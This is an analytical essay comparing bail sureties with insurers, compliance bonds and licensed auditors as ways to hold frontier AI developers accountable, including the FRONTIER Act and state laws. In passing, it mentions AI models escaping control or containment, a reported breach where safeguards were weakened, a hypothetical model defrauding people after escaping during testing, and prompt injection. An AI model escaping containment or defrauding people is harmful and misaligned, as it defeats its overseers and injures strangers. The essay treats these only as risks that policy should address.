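The cash bond is the most interesting comparison for requiring a surety from a rich company, because the principal puts up the money himself. Helland and Tabarrok found no significant difference in attendance between surety defendants and matched defendants who had paid cash, though the true effect of a surety bond could range from about one percentage point fewer missed hearings to about four points more. Still, a principal's own money seems to work about as well as a surety's when the principal has it. If that is also true of AI developers, a state could ask a wealthy developer for a deposit instead of a surety.

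Of the defendants who missed court, 40 percent of those on cash bail were still missing a year later, compared with 21 percent of those with a bondsman. Helland and Tabarrok sensibly attribute part of this difference to who misses court. Someone who will lose his entire bail doesn't forget a hearing, so the few who miss one have mostly decided to run. The two groups of absentees therefore differ in how determined they are to escape, and better pursuit can't explain all of the 25.6-point gap in the matched comparison. The share of fugitives among everyone released avoids this problem, and it is about 8 percent for cash and 3.5 percent for surety bonds. A bondsman's main advantage over the defendant's own money thus seems to come after the defendant misses court. By the same logic, a surety would improve on a developer's own deposit mainly if it could get the company to fix a breach.

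Evidence from Dallas is harder to reconcile with the result for cash. Clipper and colleagues used county records on 29,416 people booked into the Dallas County jail in 2008. These had more personal detail than Helland and Tabarrok's data, including whether each defendant was poor, married or mentally ill. After matching, defendants with a commercial bondsman had a failure rate about 10 percentage points lower than those who had paid cash. The disagreement may be partly due to how the researchers counted failures. For these releases, they recorded a failure when the court began forfeiture, not when the defendant missed a hearing. Texas judges have no fixed rule about when to begin forfeiture, and some let several absences go by first. A bondsman might prevent a forfeiture by calling with an excuse and a promise, while a defendant who paid cash would have nobody to call for him.

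The Dallas study also allows a rare comparison between bondsmen and lawyers. In Texas, a lawyer may stand surety for a client for a fee similar to a bondsman's and, like a bondsman, owes the court the full bond if the client doesn't appear. Yet the failure rate of lawyers' clients was about 12 points higher than that of matched defendants with a commercial bondsman. Clipper and colleagues point out that only the commercial firms rely on co-signers. Lawyers may also accept different clients or be too busy to make reminder calls. Either way, the threat of having to pay doesn't seem to be enough by itself, and what the guarantor does in response seems to matter too.

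Later studies are better designed, but most examine money bail rather than sureties. In Philadelphia, defendants normally pay a 10 percent deposit to the court, so bondsmen are less common than elsewhere. In February 2018 the new district attorney, Larry Krasner, announced that prosecutors would stop asking for cash bail for 25 lesser offenses. In response, magistrates increased the share of these defendants they released on their own recognizance by 11 percentage points. The number in jail hardly changed, because most of those who benefited would otherwise have been released after paying $500 or less or agreeing to supervision.

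Ouss and Stevenson (2022), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, compared these cases with cases outside the policy, before and after the announcement. They found no increase in missed hearings and could rule out a rise of more than about one percentage point. Since the policy changed the terms for only about one defendant in nine, the effect on those individuals could still be larger. But for the offenses where cash bail fell most, they could rule out an individual effect of more than one or two points. Helland and Tabarrok, using matching, had estimated that deposit bonds reduce missed hearings by about three points. The defendants weren't the same (many in Philadelphia faced only misdemeanor charges), but the difference is a reason to suspect that matching slightly overstates the effects of both deposit and surety bonds.

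Ouss and Stevenson warn that places that stop using bondsmen may need someone else to keep in touch with defendants. This need not cost much. They cite an experiment in which text-message reminders cut missed hearings by 21 percent, not far short of the 28 percent that Helland and Tabarrok attribute to surety bonds.

Other reforms say even less about sureties:

- Kentucky introduced automatic release for many low-level arrests, and Albright (2025) found that missed hearings rose by 3.3 points. But Kentucky had banned commercial bail long before.
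- Premkumar, Skelton and colleagues (2025), in *What Happened When California Suspended Bail during COVID?*, report a rise in new arrests that faded in most categories, but sureties don't normally pay for new arrests.
- New Jersey changed its constitution in 2017 so that it could replace private bail with a state-run system. That is closer to the question. However, the state brought in risk assessment and its own monitoring at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate what the bondsmen had been contributing.

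Duffy and Hynes review two studies in which defendants under government supervision came to court more often than bondsmen's clients, and find both unconvincing. In one, judges had accepted only 37 percent of the people a probation officer recommended for the program. In the other, a supervised defendant who missed court risked two years in prison, while a bondsman's client risked only the bond.

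### What the courts collect

A bondsman who had to pay for every client who missed a hearing would soon go out of business. With a 17 percent failure rate and $6,000 bonds, he would owe $1,020 per client on average and collect $600 in fees. He survives because most of the clients who miss a hearing come back. But about 3.5 percent of all clients were still missing after a year, when nearly all the usual grace periods would have run out. If courts collected on all of those bonds, they would receive about $210 per client, more than a third of the fee. Bondsmen say they need 95 percent of clients to show up to break even. On these figures, sureties should be paying courts a lot of money.

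In many places, bondsmen don't pay when a defendant misses court. Sawyer, whose organization campaigns against money bail, gathered audits and news reports of serious trouble with forfeitures in at least 28 states. Sureties and their agents owed about $26 million in Harris County, which includes Houston, and more than $35 million in Dallas County. Some of the debts were decades old. In Pennington County, South Dakota, reporters found 104 cases between 2016 and 2018 in which a judge had revoked the bond after a missed hearing. The court had not begun forfeiture in any of them. In San Francisco, officials collected $128,727 on forfeited bonds, or 0.04 percent of the value of all the bonds written over the same period.

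Sureties have many legal ways to avoid paying. Thirty-eight states give them a grace period, which lasts at least six months in ten of those states. During that time they can wait for the police to pick the defendant up, perhaps at a traffic stop. In Utah, a surety no longer owed the money if the court clerk failed to send the right notices by certified mail within 30 days. In North Carolina, a bail agent can ask the court to cancel a forfeiture, and the court must agree, whatever the reason given, unless somebody such as the district attorney objects within 20 days. Sureties that have already paid can often get the money back. Florida auditors looked at 25 cases in which an agent had paid too late to qualify for a refund, and found that the agent had received one anyway in 23 of them.

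At least 23 states have laws that let courts or regulators refuse new bonds from a company that doesn't pay. But in Pinellas County, Florida, three sureties wrote more than 7,000 new bonds, worth $24 million, while they had unpaid judgments against them. Some agents who lose their right to write bonds reopen under another name.

The bail insurers' reported losses of less than 1 percent are weaker evidence of unpaid debts than they seem. Sawyer takes the figure from the magazine *Mother Jones*, which examined 32 insurers, and compares it with an estimate by Color of Change and the ACLU that losses on other kinds of surety bonds average about 13 percent. Low losses may mean that the insurers avoid paying what they owe, but they would also result from good screening, quick recapture or plenty of collateral. The bail agent also has to pay before the insurer does, partly out of his Build-Up Fund,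 so a court could collect every dollar it was owed without the insurer reporting much of a loss. The San Francisco figure is better evidence because it measures what the city received. Even if San Francisco had only a tenth as many fugitives as the national sample from the 1990s, full collection would have brought in several times what the city received.

Duffy and Hynes argue that some apparent failures to collect are cases where the surety delivered the defendant during a grace period and no longer owed anything. They add that a government that collects only half the time can double the bond, and that a government that can't collect a debt is poorly suited to run the supervision programs that reformers want to replace bail with.

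The first reply is fair, although a defendant the police happened to find counts the same as one the surety delivered. The second is weaker if sureties respond to a larger bond by spending more to avoid paying. The third is a good point, but it doesn't help the case for sureties, because they depend on the same officials. Duffy and Hynes say that their case for commercial bail requires the state to collect every time a defendant flees and to set the bond at the full cost of the flight. When the bond is a tenth of that cost, the bondsman in their example turns down $75 of monitoring that would save society $600, much as the AI developer's surety turned down the $5 million test.

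Some people who do not oppose money bail now also complain that forfeitures are weakly enforced. Pressley and Tolman (2026), writing for the conservative group Right on Crime, argue that enforcement in Texas is so weak that bondsmen have little reason to monitor defendants. According to the Texas Public Policy Foundation, the chairman of Harris County's bail board said in 2025 that he believed forfeitures occurred "less than 1%, maybe 1%" of the time.

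A study of whether bondsmen work harder when a court starts to collect would be very useful, but nobody seems to have published one. Dallas County offered an opportunity, since its collections on forfeited bonds fell by 80 percent between 2002 and 2011. In Clipper and colleagues' data, which come from the middle of that period, commercial bonds still had the lowest failure rate in the county. Perhaps the bondsmen still expected to pay often enough to care, or perhaps defendants came to court because their co-signers could lose their houses, whether or not the court collected from bondsmen. Judges may also have become slow to start forfeitures against bondsmen, which would have lowered the measured failure rate without bringing any more defendants to court.

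### Who made the rules so lenient

Sawyer blames lobbying for most of the loopholes. The industry takes in about $2 billion a year in premiums. She reports that it has worked for decades with the American Legislative Exchange Council, which promotes model bills to state legislators, to block reforms and pass laws in its favor. Gordon (2021), in *Corporate Manipulation of Commercial Bail Regulation*, blames the insurers in particular. Gordon thinks they make it easier for the industry to capture its regulators, and proposes that states which keep cash bail remove insurers from the market and let local bondsmen charge less than the approved rate.

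This proposal would weaken the bail lobby by removing insurers, who can afford lobbyists and good lawyers. But courts want insurers behind the bonds because they have a lot of money, and without them a state would hold promises from small family firms that might not be able to pay. The same trade-off would arise with AI on a far larger scale, because only a very large company could stand surety for a frontier developer.

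Some of the leniency comes from judges rather than lobbying. Judges have long disliked forfeitures of every kind, and a California court held in 1975 that they must read the state's bail law strictly in the surety's favor. Another California court said that it was mainly protecting the relatives who had pledged their property. The theory overlooks that indemnity gives courts a reason to spare the insurer, because a sympathetic family would bear the loss. Courts would probably have less sympathy for an AI developer's shareholders.

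Of the three ways a guarantor can fail the public, bail shows the least sign of collusion with the principal. Once a defendant has run, he and his bondsman want opposite things, and it isn't worth risking a $6,000 bond to protect one customer who pays $600. Their closest shared interest is repeat business. Pressley and Tolman point out that when forfeitures are rare, a bondsman profits if his client commits another crime and needs another bond. A frontier developer would be a far more valuable customer, so the absence of collusion in bail is weak evidence that a surety would stand up to one.

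Bail bondsmen under-monitor defendants to some extent, though less than critics suggest. Defendants on surety bonds come back sooner and more often, even if relatives and the police do much of the work of bringing them back. Taxpayers also pay for some of the monitoring. In eight of ten large Colorado counties with a public supervision agency, courts regularly ordered defendants both to get a commercial bond and to report to the agency, so the bondsman could keep the fee while public employees monitored the defendant.

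The capture of rule-makers is the clearest failure of the three. The pattern appears in too many states for local incompetence to explain all of it, although most of the evidence comes from people who want to abolish the trade, and some of the lenient rules have other origins. Bail agents have sometimes gone beyond lobbying. In Wake County, North Carolina, where forfeited bail goes to the public schools, state investigators found that bail agents had conspired with court clerks to alter records in more than 300 cases. The schools sued and won $1.2 million.

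## The case for insurers as sureties

A bail insurer seldom loses much, because the bail agent and the defendant's family pay first and courts often collect nothing. People who want insurers to oversee frontier AI instead envision an insurer that would pay out of its own capital when a developer did harm, with no right to get the money back. The insurer would therefore want to know how dangerous its customer was, before it sold a policy and while the policy ran.

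### An insurer in place of an auditor

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes this argument against relying on independent verification organizations (IVOs), as several recent bills do. IVOs are private bodies that a government licenses to assess an AI developer's safety measures. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that an IVO usually gains by being lenient, because the developer chooses and pays it. An insurer has to pay claims if it is too lenient and loses the customer if it is too strict, so it does best by judging the risk correctly.

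Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the private company that certifies the safety of electrical goods, but Weil thinks its history favors insurance. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but appliance buyers still demand safety because they are usually the ones at risk. An AI developer's customers put less pressure on it for safety, because a model that escapes control might attack a company that never bought anything from the developer.

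Weil would therefore require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, neither of which requires AI expertise. The insurer would judge the developer's safety, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, but the insurer would reassess the risk sooner if there were a big change, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to let outsiders download a model, or capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. The insurer would charge more where the evidence was thin, so a developer could lower its premium by making its models easier to test.

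Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on. Weil replies that they covered satellite launches before they had any history of satellite losses, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to take on the risk. This is a good reason to think someone would sell the cover, but a weaker reason to think the price would reward safety. A high premium based on guesswork gives a developer a reason to do less AI development, but no reason to be more careful unless the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones.

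Weil limits the essay's claims to the "insurable layer," meaning harms that private capital can pay for. Extreme catastrophes would bankrupt the insurer and are so unlikely that they would hardly affect the premium, so for those risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

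Weil also argues that insurance would reduce extreme risks indirectly, because the same precautions reduce both everyday and extreme risks. Weil's example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which safeguards had been weakened and containment failed. The argument is plausible for security, containment and monitoring. It is less plausible for a precaution such as stopping a model from helping to make biological weapons, because that would do little to reduce everyday claims over chatbot errors.

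A liability insurer normally can't recover a payout from its customer, so it would have more at stake than a surety whose customer has agreed to reimburse it. But this would leave the developer with correspondingly less to lose. Whether insurance improves safety therefore depends on how well the insurer makes up for the developer's weaker incentive to prevent harm.

### When insurance reduces harm

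Trout gives the most careful account of when insurance reduces harm. It starts with an imaginary developer that has no insurance, understands its risks perfectly and always pays for the harm it does. This developer already takes the right amount of care, so insurance can only make things worse. Trout then adds the factors that make real companies less careful, the moral hazard that comes with insurance, and the insurer's efforts to prevent losses. Insurance reduces harm on balance if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, which is possible only if the company was taking too little care without insurance.

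As a made-up example, suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on safety, but competition has pushed its spending down to $60 million. Once insured, it cuts spending further, to $45 million. If the insurer's conditions then force spending up to $80 million, insurance has helped. If they force it up only to $55 million, the public would have been better off without the insurer, even though the insurer could truthfully say that it had made its customer spend more.

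Trout finds several reasons to think frontier developers take too little care:

- They are racing for a market that a few winners may dominate.
- A company that pays for safety research bears the full cost, while its competitors share the benefit.
- An accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company would like the others to pay for preventing it.
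- Startup founders tend to be overconfident, and the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

An insurer could help with some of these because it can cover many parties at once. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant, which also protects the neighbors, who pay nothing for it. A company that insures the whole neighborhood gains whenever a fire doesn't spread, so it has more reason than the homeowner to pay for prevention.

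The most familiar argument for compulsory insurance, that the injurer may be unable to pay a judgment, plays only a small part in the case for insurers as sureties. Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay any claim that an insurer could. This weakens one of Weil's arguments, that insurance would provide extra capital for judgments too large for developers to pay. Trout did think in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt the smaller startups. For the richest developers, though, an insurer would be useful only if it noticed dangers that they overlooked or got them to cooperate on safety, and both are harder to show than a shortage of money.

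The insurer can influence the developer in several ways. A deductible makes the developer pay the first part of any loss, and a premium based on risk makes it pay now for harm it might do later. The insurer can also inspect the developer or set conditions for cover. Trout suggests requiring protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI model reads. If the developer breaks the terms, the insurer can refuse to pay a claim. It can also refuse cover altogether, which is a serious threat where the law requires insurance.

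Trout collects evidence that such methods sometimes work. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that American drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and then became 30 percent safer. In the 1910s, American laws made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries, and insurers' engineers began working to prevent them. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery must have accounted for some of that.

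Pollution is the most useful comparison because the effect of insurance varied with the size of the harm. Shiyi Chen and colleagues found that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes led companies to pollute more. Haitao Yin and colleagues found that insurance seemed to reduce the harm from large accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks. Trout's explanation is that insurers take more trouble over big risks. People in the industry said that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention, and an insurer can't wait for a few catastrophes to happen before working out how to price them. Still, frontier models are a less mature technology than storage tanks, and there are far fewer of them to learn from.

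Insurers have estimated the risk of some rare disasters reasonably well when they knew what to look for. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Insurers did much worse with dangers they hadn't thought of, such as the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Trout therefore proposes that insurers regularly search for new kinds of AI disaster, which seems sensible, although they could still miss important ones.

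The worst failure in Trout's account is an insurer that reduces liability without reducing harm. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on how to avoid lawsuits, and cyber insurers have sometimes hired lawyers who keep damaging findings hidden. A bail surety does something similar when it pays lawyers to escape forfeiture. Trout's remedy is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. That leaves less to argue about in court, so preventing accidents becomes a better investment than fighting claims.

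### A narrow mandate with a high limit

Trout doesn't expect insurers to do all this unprompted, and thinks a badly designed insurance requirement could achieve almost nothing. The paper compares two designs.

| | The design Trout warns against | The design Trout proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
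| Which harms | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophes, such as chemical or biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure |
| How much cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Which insurers | Any, including a developer's own | Only those with high credit ratings, and no pure captives |
| What insurers would probably do | Sell small policies and wait for claims | Study the risk in advance and work to reduce it |

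A pure captive is an insurer owned by the single company it insures. Google and Microsoft already own some. A captive would technically satisfy an insurance requirement, but all the money and judgment would stay inside the company that the insurer is supposed to check.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Most would probably refuse to go much above $500 million. A $2 billion requirement might leave developers unable to buy cover, and Trout wants to use that shortage to push them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. If they didn't, the government could force existing insurers into a joint pool, which would cost developers more. Even at 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, and Trout thinks the major developers could afford high premiums.

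A mutual's members understand the technology, could lend it engineers, and would watch one another because they would all pay for one member's accident. In the earlier example, the surety hid a serious fault because the developer could take away an account worth $150 million. A mutual would probably be the only seller, so a developer couldn't make that threat, and a stake of even $200 million would then be enough to make honesty more profitable for the surety than hiding the fault.

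But a single insurer for the whole industry might not want safety standards to rise. Under ordinary negligence law, courts tend to judge a company's care by what the rest of the industry does. If every developer skips an expensive precaution, none looks negligent, and their shared insurer pays less. Trout expects such an insurer to bring careless companies up to the usual standard but to have much less interest in raising that standard. This is another reason Trout prefers strict liability, and the case for a mutual is much weaker without strict liability.

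Lobbying is a related worry, since bail sureties thoroughly shaped the rules on forfeiture. Trout points out that lawyers for injured people push back against insurers, and that Yiling Deng and George Zanjani found little sign that the insurance lobby influenced the liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. Bail may be a special case, because when a court fails to collect a forfeited bond, the loss falls on taxpayers who rarely hear about it, whereas the victims of an AI accident would have their own lawyers. But a mutual owned by a few of the world's richest companies would be an unusually powerful lobby.

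Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that provides AI insurance and would benefit if more companies had to buy it. Trout finished the research before joining, and AIUC didn't pay for it. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, has since joined Trout in arguing for a mutual, in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), written with Dattani. They say it would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also starts with compulsory liability insurance, but adds an industry fund for routine losses and federal reinsurance for the largest ones.

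### Why liability has to come first

A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If a developer doesn't have to compensate the people it harms, its insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to care how the developer behaves. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group whose draft report had recommended insurance while saying little about liability. They wrote that forcing companies to buy insurance wouldn't fix the problem, because premiums would stop tracking the real risk wherever the law had gaps, gave developers immunity or went unenforced. Without liability, *q*, the chance of collection in the formula for the surety's stake, falls to zero, and the size of the policy makes no difference.

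Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for the damage they do. They add that a tax on AI risk wouldn't work because nobody can measure the risk in advance. This argument is in tension with Weil's later proposal, because an insurer also has to price the risk in advance. An insurer has a better reason than a tax office to try, since it loses money if its price is too low, but that doesn't make the risk any easier to measure.

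Recent bills mostly concern verification, and some would weaken liability. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. A certified developer's insurer would then have had little left to insure. Connecticut passed a milder version in 2026, a pilot program in which certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes major developers report their safeguards. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have gone further by making them more clearly liable for certain catastrophes.

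The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee the IVOs. As introduced, the bill would give each of these developers an auditor but not a surety, though Weil thinks a single amendment could connect this system to insurance.

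### What AI insurers sell now

Some companies already combine the roles of auditor and insurer. AIUC writes a technical standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and updates it often. Periodic audits check whether a company still meets the standard, and insurance pays if something goes wrong anyway, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. The customers are mostly businesses that sell AI products. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that these businesses need insurance to win contracts and good safeguards to get insurance. Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, make a similar case for Armilla, another AI insurer, which wants to base cover on evidence from evaluations.

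Combining audits with insurance makes sense because an audit shows the insurer what it is covering, and the policy gives somebody a reason to want an accurate audit. The combination also addresses insurers' inability to see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist, which CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes as the most basic problem in this market. A 2026 commentary in Fortune likewise argues that independent verification would let an insurance market form around frontier AI.

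So far, though, the policies mainly cover commercial mishaps. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Underwriters at Lloyd's cover losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber policies now extend to deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI. Trout found that existing policies almost certainly exclude critical infrastructure failures and nuclear or radiological harm, and that they cap each claim well below what a catastrophe would cost.

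Today's market is weak evidence for the larger proposal. A business that buys an unreliable AI agent can complain, cancel the contract or choose another seller, so the seller already has good reasons to fix it. Trout expects insurance to add the least in such cases and the most where the victims are strangers and the harm is enormous, but hardly anyone sells cover for that kind of harm.

### Paying for harm or for a broken promise

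Even an insurer that did everything Weil and Trout hope for would pay victims for harm, whereas a bail surety pays the state when a defendant misses a court date, whether or not anyone was hurt. If an AI developer skips its safety tests and happens to cause no harm, its insurer pays nothing.

Weil has suggested that courts award punitive damages after near misses, set high enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. That would punish some developers that avoided a catastrophe only by luck. But some states don't let insurers cover punitive damages, and in those states the award would give the developer, but not its insurer, a reason to be careful.

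Insurers and sureties also treat deliberate wrongdoing differently. Insurance covers accidents, and an insurer may refuse to pay if its customer behaved recklessly. This discourages recklessness, but it can leave the victims with nothing in the worst cases. A bondsman has to pay even when a defendant runs away on purpose, as many do, because that is the risk he agreed to take.

A true surety bond for a developer would be a compliance bond, which pays a fixed sum when the developer breaks a safety rule. Suppose the rule requires a test before release, and skipping it carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20 billion disaster. An insurer with a $2 billion policy would expect to lose $2 million each time its customer skipped the test, even if victims always collected. A surety with a $100 million compliance bond would lose $10 million per skipped test if the state caught every breach and the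 developer repaid 90 percent. The surety would have five times as much reason to step in as the insurer, though its bond is one-twentieth the size of the policy, and the developer would lose the other $90 million. This advantage depends on detection, because if the state caught only one skipped test in five, the surety would also expect to lose $2 million.

The FRONTIER Act contains some of the parts such a bond would need. It would require large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and licensed IVOs would assess whether the framework is adequate (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A law could also require a company to have a bond behind its framework before releasing a frontier model. An IVO's report of a breach would then trigger the forfeiture and start the surety's grace period.

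A developer that writes its own framework could avoid claims on the bond by promising very little. The regulator would have to set a demanding minimum, and the act does call for rules on minimum requirements. But rules go out of date quickly in this field, and a surety would have little reason to care about dangers the bond left out, so a compliance bond would work better alongside liability insurance than in place of it.

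AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, which Weil co-wrote, proposes a scheme with some of these features. A developer would issue a catastrophe bond and pay investors a regular return while a separate legal entity held their money as collateral. If a catastrophe defined in advance occurred, the entity would release some or all of the collateral and the investors would lose that money. Regulators could make such a bond a condition of a developer's license. Collection would be much easier than in bail because the money would already be set aside. However, the bond would pay out after a catastrophe, not after a breach, and investors who had only bought a security would have little power to make the developer fix anything beforehand.

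## The case for licensed auditors who do not pay for failures

Hardly any organization has both the skill and access to find a dangerous flaw in a model and the billions of dollars needed to pay for a catastrophe. A law that let only rich guarantors vouch for AI developers would shut out small teams of specialists who may be the best judges of the danger. Supporters of licensed auditors therefore want the government to choose verifiers for their competence, check their work, and take away their licenses if they do it badly. These verifiers would owe little or no money if a model they vouched for caused harm.

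For now, the public mostly has to take developers at their word. A commentary in Fortune points out that AI companies both build their models and decide what counts as passing a test, whereas Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem can fly.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

The fullest version of the idea is Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the plan would regulate. They think legislators can't turn their goals into technical requirements fast enough, and that the industry bodies that can do so don't answer to voters. Under their plan, the government decides what outcome it wants, licensed private regulators work out how to achieve it, and every company in the field has to hire one of these regulators. A private regulator could write rules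 and inspect its clients, or build software that monitors their systems directly.

One of their examples is the risk that a model helps terrorists make biological weapons. The government would appoint an expert group to examine red-teaming companies, which attack models to find their weaknesses. A company would get a license if its methods gave high confidence that a model would not provide such help. Developers would choose and pay a licensed company. The group would keep re-examining the companies, and the government could suspend, restrict or revoke a license.

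Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, which the license is supposed to guarantee. That works only if the government can measure quality. It could soon identify a bad regulator of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. If one regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and another's have a 0.1 percent chance, the worse regulator still has a 95 percent chance of a clean record after five years. The government would have to test regulators in some other way, perhaps by giving them a model with a planted flaw. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for drones, where officials would try to get past a private regulator's protections.

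Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government can oversee five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand companies. That advantage mostly disappears at the frontier, where there are only a few developers. They acknowledge that two or three companies are too few to support a competitive market in regulators.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows heavily from them but makes the system voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit their members once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the law of civil claims for harm) over a customer's misuse of its models. A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of a model, for example if one escaped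 during testing and began defrauding people.

Ball offers the shield partly as a reward for joining and partly out of distrust of tort law. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company when a swindler calls them, and Ball thinks AI will become just as basic. Without a shield, judges and juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards, in whatever cases came up. About half of what defendants pay in tort cases also goes to lawyers and administration. The phone comparison is weaker for a model that teaches a customer to do something dangerous, since a phone line supplies no expertise.

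The most original part of Ball's plan is the penalty for lax verifiers. If the commission revokes a private body's license, every developer it certified loses its shield, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a lenient certifier, because a disaster caused by another client could expose the careful developer to lawsuits. But the rule could also make the commission reluctant to revoke a license, since doing so might expose several of the country's largest companies at once. Ball calls the mechanism blunt and would reserve it for serious misconduct. Ball also suggests weaker shields, such as one that covers only incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, or a presumption, which victims could try to rebut, that the developer took reasonable care.

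### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, developed these ideas into the IVO model and has promoted it to legislators. Unlike Ball's plan, the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory and offer no shield in return. According to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925. It was still in committee on September 9 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

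The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two separate checks. The simpler one is a yearly compliance audit of "large" frontier developers, defined as those that have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A lab that spent $10 billion but had no revenue would be exempt. The developer hires a third party with relevant expertise, but not necessarily a license, to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, and send the redacted version to the government.

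The second check applies only to a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Such a developer still needs the compliance audit, but must also retain a licensed IVO to assess continuously whether its framework and practices are good enough. This assessment includes models that the company uses only internally. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a member of Fathom, compares independent verification to a crash test and contrasts it with an audit of whether a company kept its word. The bill requires both, although much of an IVO's work would be reviewing policies and monitoring, which is less like a crash test.

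An IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad report. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do about any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether that was enough. If new evidence undermined an earlier approval, the IVO would have to send a further report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the company to stop using or developing the model.

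Strangely, the ban on result-dependent pay appears only in the rules for the compliance audit. The bill leaves conflicts of interest among IVOs to later regulations, although each IVO must certify that it has none. IVOs need the ban more than compliance auditors do, because judging whether something is good enough leaves far more room for leniency than checking whether a developer followed the framework.

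The government would have to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, which the developer had failed to carry out. This exception is sensible because a verifier shouldn't lose its license when a client ignores its warning. An IVO could also lose its license for departing from its approved methods, letting them become obsolete, or losing its independence from the AI industry.

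Fathom likes the threat of revocation but wants the government to be able to press developers to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### How the state laws differ

Illinois already has a version of the federal compliance audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. The rules on the auditor's pay and financial interests are almost the same as in the federal bill, and neither requires the auditor to have a license. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

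Connecticut's pilot first appeared in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), and a second act soon replaced it with a very similar version. According to a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the consumer protection department can approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have had the attorney general accredit private bodies.

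| Scheme | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Effect of a good verdict on the developer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer, from any qualified firms | Developer, whatever the result | No shield |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer, under rules still to be written | No shield |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, from any qualified firms | Developer, whatever the result | No shield |
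| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, from up to five approved bodies | Typically the developer | Helps in court |
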